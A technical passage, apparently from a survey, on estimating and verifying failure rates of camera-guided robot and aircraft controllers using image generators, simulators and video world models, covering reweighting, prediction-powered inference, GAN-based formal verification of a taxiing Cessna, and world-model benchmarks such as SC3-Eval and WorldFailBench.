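The F-16 result should worry a tester most, because twenty runs gave almost the same estimate and all were about 61 percent too low. A tester who judged the estimate by its spread would have trusted it. A stable error like this could arise if the flow gives the failure region too little probability, or if the ellipsoids that the method uses to approximate the region in latent space fit it poorly. Kruse and colleagues could detect the error because they had ten million simulator runs to check against.

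These failure rates are also too high to show the method's main advantage. Plain simulation would have estimated the F-16's failure rate with a standard error of about 3 percent in 300,000 runs, whereas training the flow alone took a million runs.

### From the generator to the city

In principle, another set of weights would take the tester from $P_G$ to $P_R$:

$$P_R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\left[\mathbf{1}\{x \in F\}\, \frac{p_r(x)}{p_g(x)}\right].$$

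This holds only if the generator can produce every failing image that the camera could record. For the omitted advertisement, $p_g(x) = 0$, so the ratio is undefined and there is no generated image to weight. Odunlami and colleagues distinguish cases in which the generator covers all, part or none of the real distribution. Reweighting requires full coverage, which they consider nearly impossible to verify in realistic settings.

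Nobody has a formula for $p_r(x)$ either. A common workaround is to train a detector to tell real images from generated ones, using equal numbers of both. If the detector gives an image probability $d$ of being real, then $d/(1-d)$ estimates the ratio. An image with $d = 0.5$ gets a weight of 1. But a nearly perfect detector gives almost every generated image a $d$ close to zero, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the few it mistakes for real ones.

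Reweighting is much more practical when a few named quantities describe the test. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* applies it to a neural network that detects runways. Each test case is an approach defined by its glide slope angle and distance to the runway, and an explicit operational model gives the probability of each combination. The $p$ in the weights then describes how aircraft approach runways, which a tester can check against flight records. The images still come from a simulator, so the estimate also depends on how well the simulator renders a runway.

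### Why latent density isn't image density

It is tempting to use the prior density of a latent as a measure of how likely its image is. The density formula for normalizing flows from the first section shows why this fails. In terms of the generator, it is

$$p_g(x) = p(z)\, \left\lvert \det \frac{\partial G}{\partial z} \right\rvert^{-1}, \qquad x = G(z).$$

Where the generator stretches the space around $z$ more, the same probability spreads over a larger region of images and the density is lower.

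Suppose a flow uses one latent number $z$ to set one brightness value. The latents $-1$ and $1$ have the same prior density, 0.242. If brightness changes by 0.1 per unit of $z$ around $-1$ and by 10 per unit around $1$, the image densities are 2.42 and 0.0242, which differ by a factor of 100. With many latents, small differences multiply, so stretching each of 512 directions by 1 percent more lowers the image density by a factor of about 160.

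The failing latent with the highest prior density may not produce the most likely failing image. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020) encountered this mismatch in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, when they searched for the smallest latent changes that would make a face classifier fail. In one setting, about half of the changed faces had visible artifacts, even though their latents had a higher prior density than those of the original faces. The estimate of $P_G$ doesn't have this problem, because a tester who draws latents from the prior and renders them samples from $p_g$.

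Many GANs and VAEs have no image density. A GAN with 512 latent numbers that draws color images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels can fill at most a 512-dimensional surface in a space of about 3.1 million dimensions. This surface has no volume, like an infinitely thin sheet of paper in a room, and camera noise alone would put practically every real photograph off it. The ratio $p_r/p_g$ is then useless and the total variation distance between $p_r$ and $p_g$ is 1, even if every generated image looks like a photograph. Flows and diffusion models may fill the whole space, and Odunlami and colleagues consider their case less clear.

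The failure rates can still be the same when the distance is 1. If a real frame is very close to a generated one, a controller whose output changes slowly with its input will give nearly the same output for both. Odunlami and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for binary classifiers. They draw a ball around each generated image that the classifier gets right, small enough that neither the classifier's answer nor the correct answer can change inside it. The classifier's error rate on real images then exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at most the share of real images outside all the balls.

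This way of thinking about coverage is sensible but hard to apply, because a tester would have to know how quickly the correct answer can change as the pixels change, and nobody knows this for street scenes.

### What latent robustness scores measure

The 2020 study by Buzhinsky and colleagues used small classifiers and generators that are now old, but it is still useful because it defines several rates that a tester can compute with one generator. These rates differ greatly, as the table shows for one of the study's classifiers, which told bedrooms from church exteriors.

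| Images | Share classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 97.5% |
| Images from random latents | 99.0% |
| Real photographs, encoded and decoded by the generator | 97.3% |
| Encoded and decoded photographs, after a search for a nearby latent that causes an error | 43.5% |
| Images from random latents, after the same kind of search | 23.5% |

The 99.0 percent corresponds to $1 - P_G$. The 97.3 percent applies to real scenes redrawn by the generator, which keep the proportions of the real dataset but lose some detail. The two lowest figures aren't success rates to expect in use, because a search program chose the change to each latent, and they depend on how far the program was allowed to move. Reading 43.5 percent as a failure rate of 56.5 percent would give a figure more than 20 times the 2.5 percent measured on real photographs.

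Whether classifiers were more accurate on real or generated images also depended on the dataset. All five classifiers for handwritten digits made more errors on generated digits than on real ones. One had an error rate of 1.6 percent on generated digits and 0.8 percent on real ones. All five classifiers for bedrooms and churches made fewer errors on generated images, although many of those images had visible flaws. The real test set for bedrooms and churches had only 600 scenes, so the size of each gap is uncertain. But a tester with only the generated images couldn't have known whether the error rate on them was higher or lower than on real images.

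### Newer generators, narrower data

*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues, 2026) found that this gap has in some respects widened as generators have improved. The study compared images of 200 ImageNet classes from each of thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. When the prompts contained only the class name, classifiers trained on images from newer models did worse on real photographs. Classifiers trained on real photographs, however, scored higher on images from newer models.

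Those rising scores are the bigger problem for a tester, because a robot's controller usually trains on real frames. If a company switched to a newer image generator, its measured failure rate could fall without any change to the controller.

A further comparison used features from CLIP to measure density, which counts how many generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage, the share of real images with at least one generated image nearby. Several models had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered around some kinds of real photograph and missed others. Prompting with detailed captions of real photographs raised coverage considerably. A robotics company could caption frames from its own robots in the same way. The prompts would then also reflect the city's proportions of night scenes and advertisements, as far as the captions mention them.

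However, captions did little to improve texture and fine detail. Part of the loss of detail comes from the autoencoder that many diffusion models use to compress images, and a better prompt can't restore what the autoencoder removes. Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained a classifier on only the finest detail in the results. The classifier was 37.6 percent accurate on real photographs, compared with 51.6 percent after training on the originals.

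The study covers open models and mostly everyday object classes, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for street scenes or the best closed generators. But it does show that better-looking generated images aren't enough evidence that a failure rate will carry over to real images.

Odunlami and colleagues matched the content of real and generated images as closely as they could. They used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 real photographs of big cats and bears, then gave the captions to FLUX.2 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 3.0. This produced 32,200 images, with only 1,000 from HunyuanImage because of the cost. Their detector still separated real from generated images almost perfectly.

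The researchers then trained classifiers to do well on generated images but as badly as possible on real photographs, by giving the real photographs wrong labels. The most extreme classifier had an error rate of at most 0.5 percent on generated images and 99.25 percent on real ones, so a good score on generated images can't by itself guarantee anything about real ones. They stress that ordinary training would almost never produce such a network.

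The result for ordinary networks was much more encouraging. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 networks of widely varying design on generated images alone, then tested them on both generated and real images. For each generator, networks with higher error on generated images also tended to have higher error on real ones. For Qwen-Image, the generated error accounted for 92 percent of the variation in the real error ($r^2 = 0.92$).

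This correlation is good evidence that generated images can be used to compare systems, but not that they can be used to measure a real failure rate. If the error on real images were always three times the error on generated images plus 2 percentage points, the correlation would be perfect, but a 1 percent error on generated images would mean a 5 percent error on real ones. A tester needs real images to learn that relation. The correlation may also be weaker among a few good controllers than among 90 networks that include some poor ones. In addition, none of the networks was trained on real images, whereas a robot's controller would be.

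### Correcting generated results with real trials

If a company can run some real trials, it can measure the generator's error and subtract it. In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method for combining a few trustworthy measurements with many predictions.

Suppose the tester runs $n$ real crossings and makes a generated version of each. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the controller fails at the real crossing and 0 otherwise, and let $f_i$ be the same for the generated version. The tester also makes generated versions of $N$ further crossings, with outcomes $f'_j$. The estimate is

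$$\hat{P}_R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i).$$

The last term, called the rectifier, measures how far the generated outcomes are off on average. If both groups of crossings are random samples from the operating distribution, then the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] + \mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[f] = \mathbb{E}[Y] = P_R.$$

The bias of the generated images cancels, whatever its size, so the estimate is right on average even if the generator is poor. The tester doesn't need image densities.

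Suppose an early prototype fails at 20 of 200 real crossings, at 12 of their generated versions, and at 5 percent of another 10,000 generated crossings. In the 200 pairs, the failure rate is 10 percent on real images and 6 percent on generated ones, so the generated images understate it by 4 points. Adding those 4 points to the 5 percent gives a corrected estimate of 9 percent.

How much the generated images add depends on whether the same crossings cause trouble in both versions. Since the two groups are independent, the variance is

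$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}.$$

If the prototype failed at both versions of 10 crossings, the standard error is 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for the 200 real crossings alone. Reaching 1.7 points with only real crossings would take about 300 of them. Adding more generated images would shrink only the term with $N$, which is already tiny.

If real and generated outcomes are unrelated, subtracting one from the other only adds noise. An adaptive version of the method gives the generated outcomes less weight when they predict real outcomes poorly, but it must estimate that weight from the same few real trials. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that even this version is worse than real data alone when the correlation is too low. For Gaussian data, it helps only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of real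 trials. This threshold is 0.24 for 20 trials and 0.13 for 60.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. It uses a physics simulator with 3D models instead of an image generator, but the statistics are the same. Each trial got a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

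In one experiment, researchers tested a robot arm trained only to pick up a tomato on other objects. Its scores on 60 real objects had a correlation of 0.72 with its scores on their simulated copies. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16. The researchers estimated that the simulator saved over 25 percent of the hardware trials they would otherwise have needed for the same precision. With a general-purpose control model, for which the correlation was 0.59, the saving was a little over 20 percent.

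To get those correlations, they had to give the real and simulated runs the same random seed and average each simulated result over 20 slightly different starting positions. When they restricted the general-purpose model to three easier starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator gave no benefit.

A saving of a fifth to a quarter is useful but modest, considering that simulated trials need very few resources. The rectifier limits the saving. In a check with up to 50,000 simulated trials, the interval stopped narrowing after about 5,000 because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 real comparisons.

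### What the correction can't fix

The derivation assumes that the further generated crossings follow the operating distribution. If the tester draws latents from the prior, the crossings follow $p_g$ instead and the correction fails. Suppose the prototype fails at 6 percent of generated crossings when their conditions match the city's, but at only 3 percent when they are drawn from the prior. The rectifier still adds 4 points, so the estimate is 7 percent when it should be 10. To avoid this, the company would have to sample real combinations of route, time and weather, and then generate an image for each combination.

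Even Badithela and colleagues couldn't fully meet this condition, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. They took their extra simulated objects from a separate library, which they filtered to resemble the real set. If the library objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the rectifier wouldn't remove that difference.

Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could use a video world model to supply the generated half of each pair. However, such models tend to show failed grasps as successful, which introduces error into the success rates. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced the average error only from 12.92 to 7.08 points.

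The correction also applies to only one version of the controller. Retraining can change which real and generated crossings cause failures, so the company needs new pairs after each major update. Because the method corrects an average, it doesn't show which generated failures are genuine or what caused them.

Rare failures remain the hardest problem. In the advertisement example, the omitted condition causes a failure at one real crossing in 1,000, so a sample of 200 real crossings has only an 18 percent chance of including any of these failures. In the other 82 percent of cases, the rectifier does not reflect the missing condition, and the corrected estimate is as wrong as the original.

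A properly computed confidence interval would at least show this uncertainty. If the generated versions miss no real failures in 200 pairs, the missed-failure rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent of crossings, at 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 0.01 percent, the company would need about 30,000 real crossings, each with a generated version, and no missed failures.

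## What can be proved about a camera-guided controller with a generator?

A failure rate comes from a sample of images, and a sample can miss rare failures. Formal verification instead proves that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given set. If the set contains all the images a generator can produce, the proof covers them all, but it doesn't apply to images outside the set.

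*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to a small aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera on its right wing. Several later studies have examined the same aircraft.

### The aircraft and its generator

The aircraft is a Cessna 208B that taxis at 5 meters per second in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. Its state consists of its distance $p$ from the centerline in meters and the angle $\theta$ between its heading and the runway in degrees. The runway's edges are 10 meters from the centerline.

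The controller comes from Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. Once per second, a program crops the camera frame, shrinks it to a grayscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and shifts the pixel values so that they average 0.5. A small network estimates $p$ and $\theta$ from the 128 pixels. In the 2021 study, a fixed rule then turned these estimates into a steering angle,

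$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}.$$

If the aircraft is 5 meters to one side of the center and pointing straight ahead, and the estimates are right, it steers 3.7 degrees back toward the center.

Verifying the controller directly would have required specifying which arrays of 128 pixels look like a runway, which nobody knows how to do. The researchers therefore trained a conditional GAN that generates the image for a given $p$ and $\theta$. Two latents account for all other variation in the image, mainly the distance along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centerline is in view. They then trained a simpler generator to reproduce the GAN's images, because verification tools required a simple network.

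They then joined this generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers (position, heading and two latents), generates an image as an intermediate step, and returns the estimates that set the steering.

### From steering limits to a proof

Katz and colleagues divided positions from −11 to 11 meters and headings from −30 to 30 degrees into 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 in total. Each cell is about 17 centimeters wide and covers about half a degree. For each cell $c$, a verification program calculated the lowest steering angle the controller could choose,

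$$\phi_{\min}(c) = \min_{(p,\theta)\in c,\; z\in[-0.8,\,0.8]^2} \big(-0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}\big),$$

and the highest one in the same way. The program first computes limits that are certain to contain the true values but may be too wide. It then splits the inputs into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation until the limits are within 0.0001 of the true ones.

The aircraft's motion follows from the steering angle:

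$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi,$$

where $v$ is the speed, $L$ the 5 meters between the front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ the time step. Suppose, with invented steering limits, that a cell covers positions from 5.00 to 5.17 meters and headings from 0 to 0.47 degrees, and that the controller could steer anywhere between −4.5 and −3.0 degrees. After one second, the heading is between about −4.5 and −2.5 degrees and the position between about 4.8 and 5.1 meters. The aircraft could be in any of ten or more cells, and the program keeps all of them.

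To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, the program marks every cell beyond 10 meters. It then marks every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell can't leave the runway. The program always rounds outward, so it may include moves the aircraft can't make and mark some cells that are safe. On the runway, the marked cells were those where the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outward, and probably had no time to turn.

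To prove that the aircraft moves toward the center, the program works forward instead. It starts with all cells on the runway with headings within 10 degrees of straight, and repeatedly replaces them with the cells the aircraft could reach next. After 16 seconds, the set had shrunk to a small region near the center and stopped changing, so the aircraft can't leave it.

### What the proof covers

The first result, written out in full, is that

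$$|p_t| \le 10 \quad \text{for all times } t \text{ and all latents } z_0, z_1, \ldots \in [-0.8,\,0.8]^2,$$

provided that the aircraft starts in an unmarked cell and sees only what this generator draws. The latents can change at every step, so the proof even covers image sequences that no real runway would produce, such as centerline dashes that come and go at random. In this respect it is stricter than necessary.

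The generator learned only from 10,000 simulator images of a 200-meter stretch of one runway, starting about 300 meters from the runway's beginning. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. Julian and colleagues had already found some evidence that the controller could cope with them. They ran 400 simulations under four cloud conditions between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., and the aircraft was never more than about a meter from the center after the first 20 seconds. But those were ordinary tests, and the proof doesn't cover their conditions.

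Testing more of the runway and more times of day can change the results a lot. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested an experimental Boeing system with a different network in the same simulator. They varied the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1 percent of about 4,000 runs. The system performed badly in early-morning light and veered off where a second runway crossed the first, about 1,450 meters along. On clear afternoons its performance also fluctuated as the aircraft's shadow moved through the picture, which stopped when the researchers turned shadows off. A generator trained on a 200-meter stretch of runway without an intersection can't produce an image of one, whatever latent values it is given.

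### How the generator's faults entered

Artifacts cause false failures in a failure search, and they also make a proof harder, because the proof has to hold for them too. After their first verification runs, Katz and colleagues noticed that the generator often drew artifacts when a latent was near the edge of its range. They had trained it with both latents between −1 and 1, so they narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8, a form of truncation.

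The smaller square has 64 percent of the original's area, so the proof leaves out 36 percent of the latents used in training and establishes a weaker claim than the researchers set out to prove. Shrinking the square is reasonable because no camera records a generator's artifacts, and it hardly affected how well the generator matched the training images. But nobody showed that every image in the removed border was defective, and the researchers chose the new range after seeing results for the old one.

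A generator can also leave images out, which is harder to notice. Katz and colleagues trained a second simple generator directly against the GAN's discriminator, and it drew the gaps between the centerline dashes but not the dashes. This is mode collapse, a common fault in which a GAN settles on a few kinds of image that fool the discriminator. Katz and colleagues saw the problem and used the other generator.

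Verification wouldn't necessarily reveal that a generator leaves out images. A proof for one set of images also holds for any subset, so removing images can only make the proof easier. A tester who judged generators by how many cells could be verified with them would therefore tend to favor those that leave images out.

### How close is close enough?

To detect missing images, Katz and colleagues measured recall, the share of training images that the generator can nearly reproduce. For each training image $o_i$, taken in state $s_i$, they used the verification program to find the distance to the nearest generated image,

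$$d_i = \min_{z} \lVert G(s_i, z) - o_i \rVert_2 .$$

Recall at a chosen distance $r$ is then the share of training images with $d_i \le r$. A distance of 1 is equivalent to turning one white pixel black, although the difference is usually spread over the whole image. Distances were clearly larger for the generator that left out the dashes, so the metric detected the omission.

Recall measured against the training images can't reveal anything missing from those images. If none of them shows rain, a generator that never produces rain can still have perfect recall.

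A small distance between two images also doesn't guarantee the same steering. Julian and colleagues searched for slight changes to each frame that would push the aircraft off course, and found that changing each pixel by at most 0.028, on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to take it off the taxiway in 26 steps. For a 128-pixel frame, that is a distance of at most $0.028 \times \sqrt{128} \approx 0.32$, less than a third of the distance produced by changing one pixel from 0 to 1.

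The generator's errors are of a similar size. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reports a typical error of 0.041 per pixel when the 2021 generator is compared with 1,002 of the runway images. The paper's newer generator reduced this to 0.032, even though only the older one had seen those images in training. Neither figure shows that the controller would fail on the real images. Julian and colleagues chose every change to do the most damage, whereas a generator's errors aren't chosen that way, and the comparison kept the latents at their central values instead of looking for the best match. But with errors this large, pixel distance alone can't rule out a failure.

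Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, found that a generator with lower image error can have much higher control error. They trained two generators for a simulated car that has to climb a hill. One was trained only to match the real images, with extra weight on the pixels that matter to the controller. The other was also trained to make images that lead the controller to the same output as the real ones. The first had lower image error (0.0023 compared with 0.0029) but much higher average control error (0.248 compared with 0.018). When the training put too much weight on control output, the images got much worse while the control error stayed low, so the generator had fitted that one controller instead of the camera.

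A proof can allow for the gap between real and generated images. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, assume that every real image lies within some distance $\varepsilon$ of a generated one:

$$\sup_{s,\,\omega}\; \inf_{z}\; \lVert x(s,\omega) - G(s,z) \rVert \le \varepsilon,$$

where $x(s,\omega)$ is the real image in state $s$ and environment $\omega$. If the assumption holds and the controller is safe on every image within $\varepsilon$ of a generated one, it is also safe with the real camera.

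A tester needs this kind of guarantee, but its assumption is very hard to check. The assumption concerns the worst image in any state and any environment, while Ma and colleagues report the average error on a set of test images. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 images could mean 999 perfect matches and one error of 10. They also give no numerical value for $\varepsilon$. Their runway images are still 8 by 16 pixels, although a drone in the same study uses 64 by 64.

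Their other contribution reduces the amount of verification. Instead of covering all starting states, they draw $N$ at random and verify each one for all latents. With probability $1-\delta$, the share of safe starting states is then at least

$$\frac{\text{number verified}}{N} - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The paper used 2,000 starting states and $\delta = 0.05$, so the subtraction is about 3 percentage points. Even if every sampled state passed, the guarantee would cover only about 97 percent of starts, and it would still depend on the assumption about $\varepsilon$.

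### Tighter proofs and larger images

The 2021 method rounds outward at every step, and the errors accumulate. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduces these errors by adding the equations of motion to the combined network, so the program no longer pairs a position with a steering angle that belongs to a different position in the same cell. The paper also joins two steps into one larger network, which halves how often the program has to round to whole cells.

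For the taxiing aircraft, the final region shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 240. This took 3,955 hours of computing for two joined steps, compared with 51 hours for one. In this rerun, the original method converged after 22 seconds instead of the 16 reported in 2021, a difference that Cai and colleagues don't explain. The smaller region still concerns the same generator and therefore the same 200 meters of runway.

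They also studied a car that has to brake for a stopped vehicle, using 32-by-32-pixel images. The state is the car's speed and its distance from that vehicle, divided into 10,000 cells. Akinwande and colleagues later applied a combination of verification methods to the same problem.

| Study | Source of images | Verified safe | Found unsafe | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | GAN, grayscale | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
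| Akinwande and colleagues | same GAN, grayscale | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | newer generator, color | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Resolving every cell in the second row is a real advance in verification, but it is less impressive as evidence about a car. The proofs cover only values between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of the GAN's four latents. The description of the network gives the latents a standard Gaussian distribution. If training used the same distribution, a random draw would fall inside the verified range about four times in a billion, so the proofs would cover almost none of the variation the GAN learned. Akinwande and colleagues also found that the GAN's images match the average brightness of the scene but lose its structure. They tested it on frames they had rendered themselves, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

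Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a controller that is safe with the GAN's images isn't guaranteed to be safe in the real world. The other groups say much the same about their own generators.

Geng and colleagues remove the latents, so they don't have to choose a latent range, and the generator produces exactly one image for each state. Across four control tasks, this made the verified limits 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But a generator without latents can't produce different images of the same state, such as a road in sunshine and in shade.

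### Using the simulator instead

A tester with a simulator can skip the generator and search for dangerous states directly. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) did this for the same aircraft type, runway and steering rule in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They added distance along the runway as a third state variable and made a grid of about a million states. For each state, the simulator rendered the camera image and the controller computed the steering command.

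They then worked backward from the runway's edges. Let $\ell(s)$ be the distance from state $s$ to the nearest edge, negative if the aircraft is off the runway, and let $s(\tau)$ be the state after time $\tau$. The program calculates

$$V(s) = \min_{\tau \in [0,T]} \ell\big(s(\tau)\big),$$

the closest the aircraft will come to leaving when it starts from $s$. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, the start is unsafe. Because the value of each state follows from the values of its neighbors, the program doesn't have to simulate a full run from every state.

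The map of unsafe starts had a strange bulge around 110 meters along the runway. When the researchers simulated a run from inside it, the aircraft followed a painted marking at the side of the runway as if it were the centerline, and drove off the runway. When they covered the marking with a runway-colored patch, the aircraft stayed on. It also stayed on at night, because the marking was too dark to mislead the controller. Elsewhere along the runway, the controller did worse at night because it couldn't see the real centerline well.

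A company can act on a failure like this, for example by adding images of side markings to the training set. Based on the stated distances, the marking is nearly 200 meters before the stretch on which Katz and colleagues trained their generator. The failure is consistent with their proof, but it shows how little a pilot can conclude from the proof about the rest of the runway.

The whole analysis took about 6.5 hours, compared with an estimated 67.5 days to simulate a run from every state on the grid. This comparison overstates the time saved a little, because random simulation found the marking failure about once in 145 runs, which takes about 15 minutes at 6 seconds per run. The map's advantage is that it shows all the unsafe starts together, so a person can spot an odd shape and investigate it.

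The map is an approximation, not a proof, because the program computes the controller's output only at the grid points. It also applies to only one time of day, so morning and night need separate calculations. The grid grows quickly with the number of state variables, and the analysis took 6.5 days for an indoor robot with five.

### The case for a conditional generator

Verification through a generator avoids much of the trouble with latent-space search. The tester gives the generator a position and a heading, so the state behind every image is known. A cell that the program can't verify can therefore be described in words, such as "9 meters right of center and pointing outward". Nobody has to label the images either, since the safety rule concerns the aircraft's position, which the equations of motion supply.

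This works only if the generator's images match the requested positions. Katz and colleagues checked this indirectly and found that the controller's estimates had similar errors on real and generated images, and that simulated runs from nine starting positions looked alike with both. For a simple scene such as a runway, that is fairly good evidence. The proof also covers all the states between those nine positions, which tests can't do.

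The two latents still have no names, so a range of −0.8 to 0.8 doesn't correspond to any particular set of conditions. Akinwande and colleagues addressed this in the color version of the braking problem with a generator whose only latent is the height of the sun, which they varied from 0 to 90 degrees over 240 simulated drives. A verified cell then means the car stops in time for any height of the sun, at least in this generator's images. People can understand that claim and check it against a camera. It doesn't cover rain or a dirty lens, and Akinwande and colleagues note that nothing formally connects their generator to a real camera.

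The number of named states also has to be small. The grayscale braking proof took 1,043 GPU-hours for two state variables, or about six minutes per cell. At the same average time per cell, a third variable with 100 steps would raise the total to roughly 100,000 GPU-hours. The delivery robot would need variables for its own position and speed, the signal, and every pedestrian and car near the crossing.

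## Do video world models show how and when robots fail?

A video world model learns from recorded video how a scene changes after each of the robot's actions, so it doesn't need a list of variables for every pedestrian and car. The best evidence on whether testers can rely on it comes from tests with robot arms that handle household objects. The system under test is the robot's policy, the program that chooses its actions.

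### Running a robot inside generated video

The test starts from a real camera frame $o_0$ and an instruction such as "put the cup on the plate". The policy $\pi$ takes the frame and outputs a short sequence of motor commands. The world model $W$ then generates the frames that should follow, and the latest of these goes back to the policy as its next camera image:

$$a_t = \pi(\hat{o}_t), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = W(\hat{o}_t, a_t, \epsilon_t),$$

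where $\epsilon_t$ is the random noise behind each prediction. The loop repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time. A person or a vision-language model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

After the first step, the policy receives only generated images, so one wrong frame can change every later action and frame. Suppose the world model shows the gripper closing around a cup when a real gripper would have closed just beside it. The next frame shows the cup rising, so the policy moves on to the plate, and the world model generates a successful delivery of a cup that the real robot would have left on the table.

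The feedback can also reduce the effect of the world model's errors. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies in two ways. In open loop, the world model received commands recorded from a real robot run. In closed loop, the policy responded to the generated frames. On the task used to train the world model, the correlation with real success rates was 0.959 in open loop and 0.984 in closed loop. If the world model draws the cup a centimeter too far to the left, a policy that responds to the picture can still grasp it, while the recorded commands would miss. But on a task left out of training, the correlation was 0.962 in open loop and 0.870 in closed loop, so a tester can't count on the policy to make up for the world model's errors.

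SC3-Eval also has a way to stop a run that has gone wrong. Its network can work in reverse and estimate the commands $\hat{a}_i$ from the generated frames. After each group of $l$ commands, the program computes

$$U = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=t}^{t+l-1} \lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert_2$$

and ends the run if $U$ exceeds a threshold. This catches video in which the arm doesn't move as commanded. It's less suited to errors in what happens to the objects, because an arm can move exactly as commanded while a cup rises that should have slipped.

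### How well the success rates agree

Tseng and colleagues trained their world model on 381 hours of a real robot clearing a table, with 12 kinds of utensils and trash. They then tested seven versions of one policy on the real robot and in generated video. People who didn't know which videos were real scored each run on whether the robot followed the instruction, lifted the object and put it in the right place. The closed-loop correlation between real and generated results was 0.929 across the original task and a variant with the destinations swapped.

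They also measured ranking errors. For each result, they took the largest real difference between it and any other result that the world model ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.022 on the original task, so the world model misordered only results about 2 percentage points apart. On the swapped task, the average was 0.171, or about 17 points.

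These are good results for choosing between versions of a policy on a familiar task. Google DeepMind's robotics team has also evaluated its policies in a simulator built on the video model Veo. But the high correlation in SC3-Eval comes partly from how the researchers computed it. They pooled the scores of seven policies on three criteria into 21 points. A robot normally has to lift an object before it can place it, so lifting will tend to score higher than placing in both real and generated video. That alone would produce some correlation, even if the world model's scores didn't reflect any differences between the policies.

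In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) computed the correlation separately for each task and found much weaker agreement. Ctrl-World and Cosmos-Predict 2.5, two of the world models Tseng and colleagues used for comparison, had closed-loop correlations of 0.871 and 0.897 on the original table-clearing task. In WorldFailBench's main simulator, their correlations averaged 0.173 and −0.083.

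Other differences may have contributed. WorldFailBench covered 20 tasks in that simulator, and its policies had one camera view, while SC3-Eval's had three. Still, a correlation of 0.9 on one task may not carry over to others.

### What WorldFailBench compared

Most earlier benchmarks compared only final outcomes. WorldFailBench reports that WMBench, released with the world-model study GigaWorld-1, also compared the outcomes of subtasks. WorldFailBench tests whether the generated failures match the robot's failures.

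The researchers first collected 6,900 reference runs, 50 for each combination of task and policy. 5,000 came from RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots, with 20 tasks and five policies. Another 1,500 came from LIBERO, a single-arm simulator, with ten tasks and three policies. The last 400 came from a real G1 humanoid robot that swept up trash or collected clothes, with four policies for each task.

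They then fine-tuned each world model on demonstrations from the same platform and ran the policies in it from the same opening frames. They tested seven world models on RoboTwin and six on the other two platforms. Two vision-language models judged whether each generated run had succeeded, and an expert settled their disagreements. Two other experts labeled the type and stage of every failure, and a third resolved disputes.

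Simulator results also vary between runs, so the researchers ran the policies in each simulator a second time to see how much disagreement to expect from chance.

The first test concerns the type of failure. In a planning failure, the robot goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it tries the right thing and fails, for example by dropping the cup. If $f(c)$ is the share of all runs that end in a failure of type $c$, the error is the average of

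$$\lvert f_{\text{ref}}(c) - f_{\text{wm}}(c) \rvert$$

over the two types. The second test does the same for the stage at which the run went wrong, such as reaching, grasping or placing, but adds the differences up instead of averaging them. The result can range from 0 to 2.

The table shows the RoboTwin results. One correlation measures whether policies that succeed more often in the simulator also succeed more often in the world model. The other measures whether policies that fail more often at a given stage in the simulator also fail more often at that stage in the world model.

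| World model | Correlation of success rates | Error in type frequency (points) | Total stage error (0 to 2) | Correlation of stage failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
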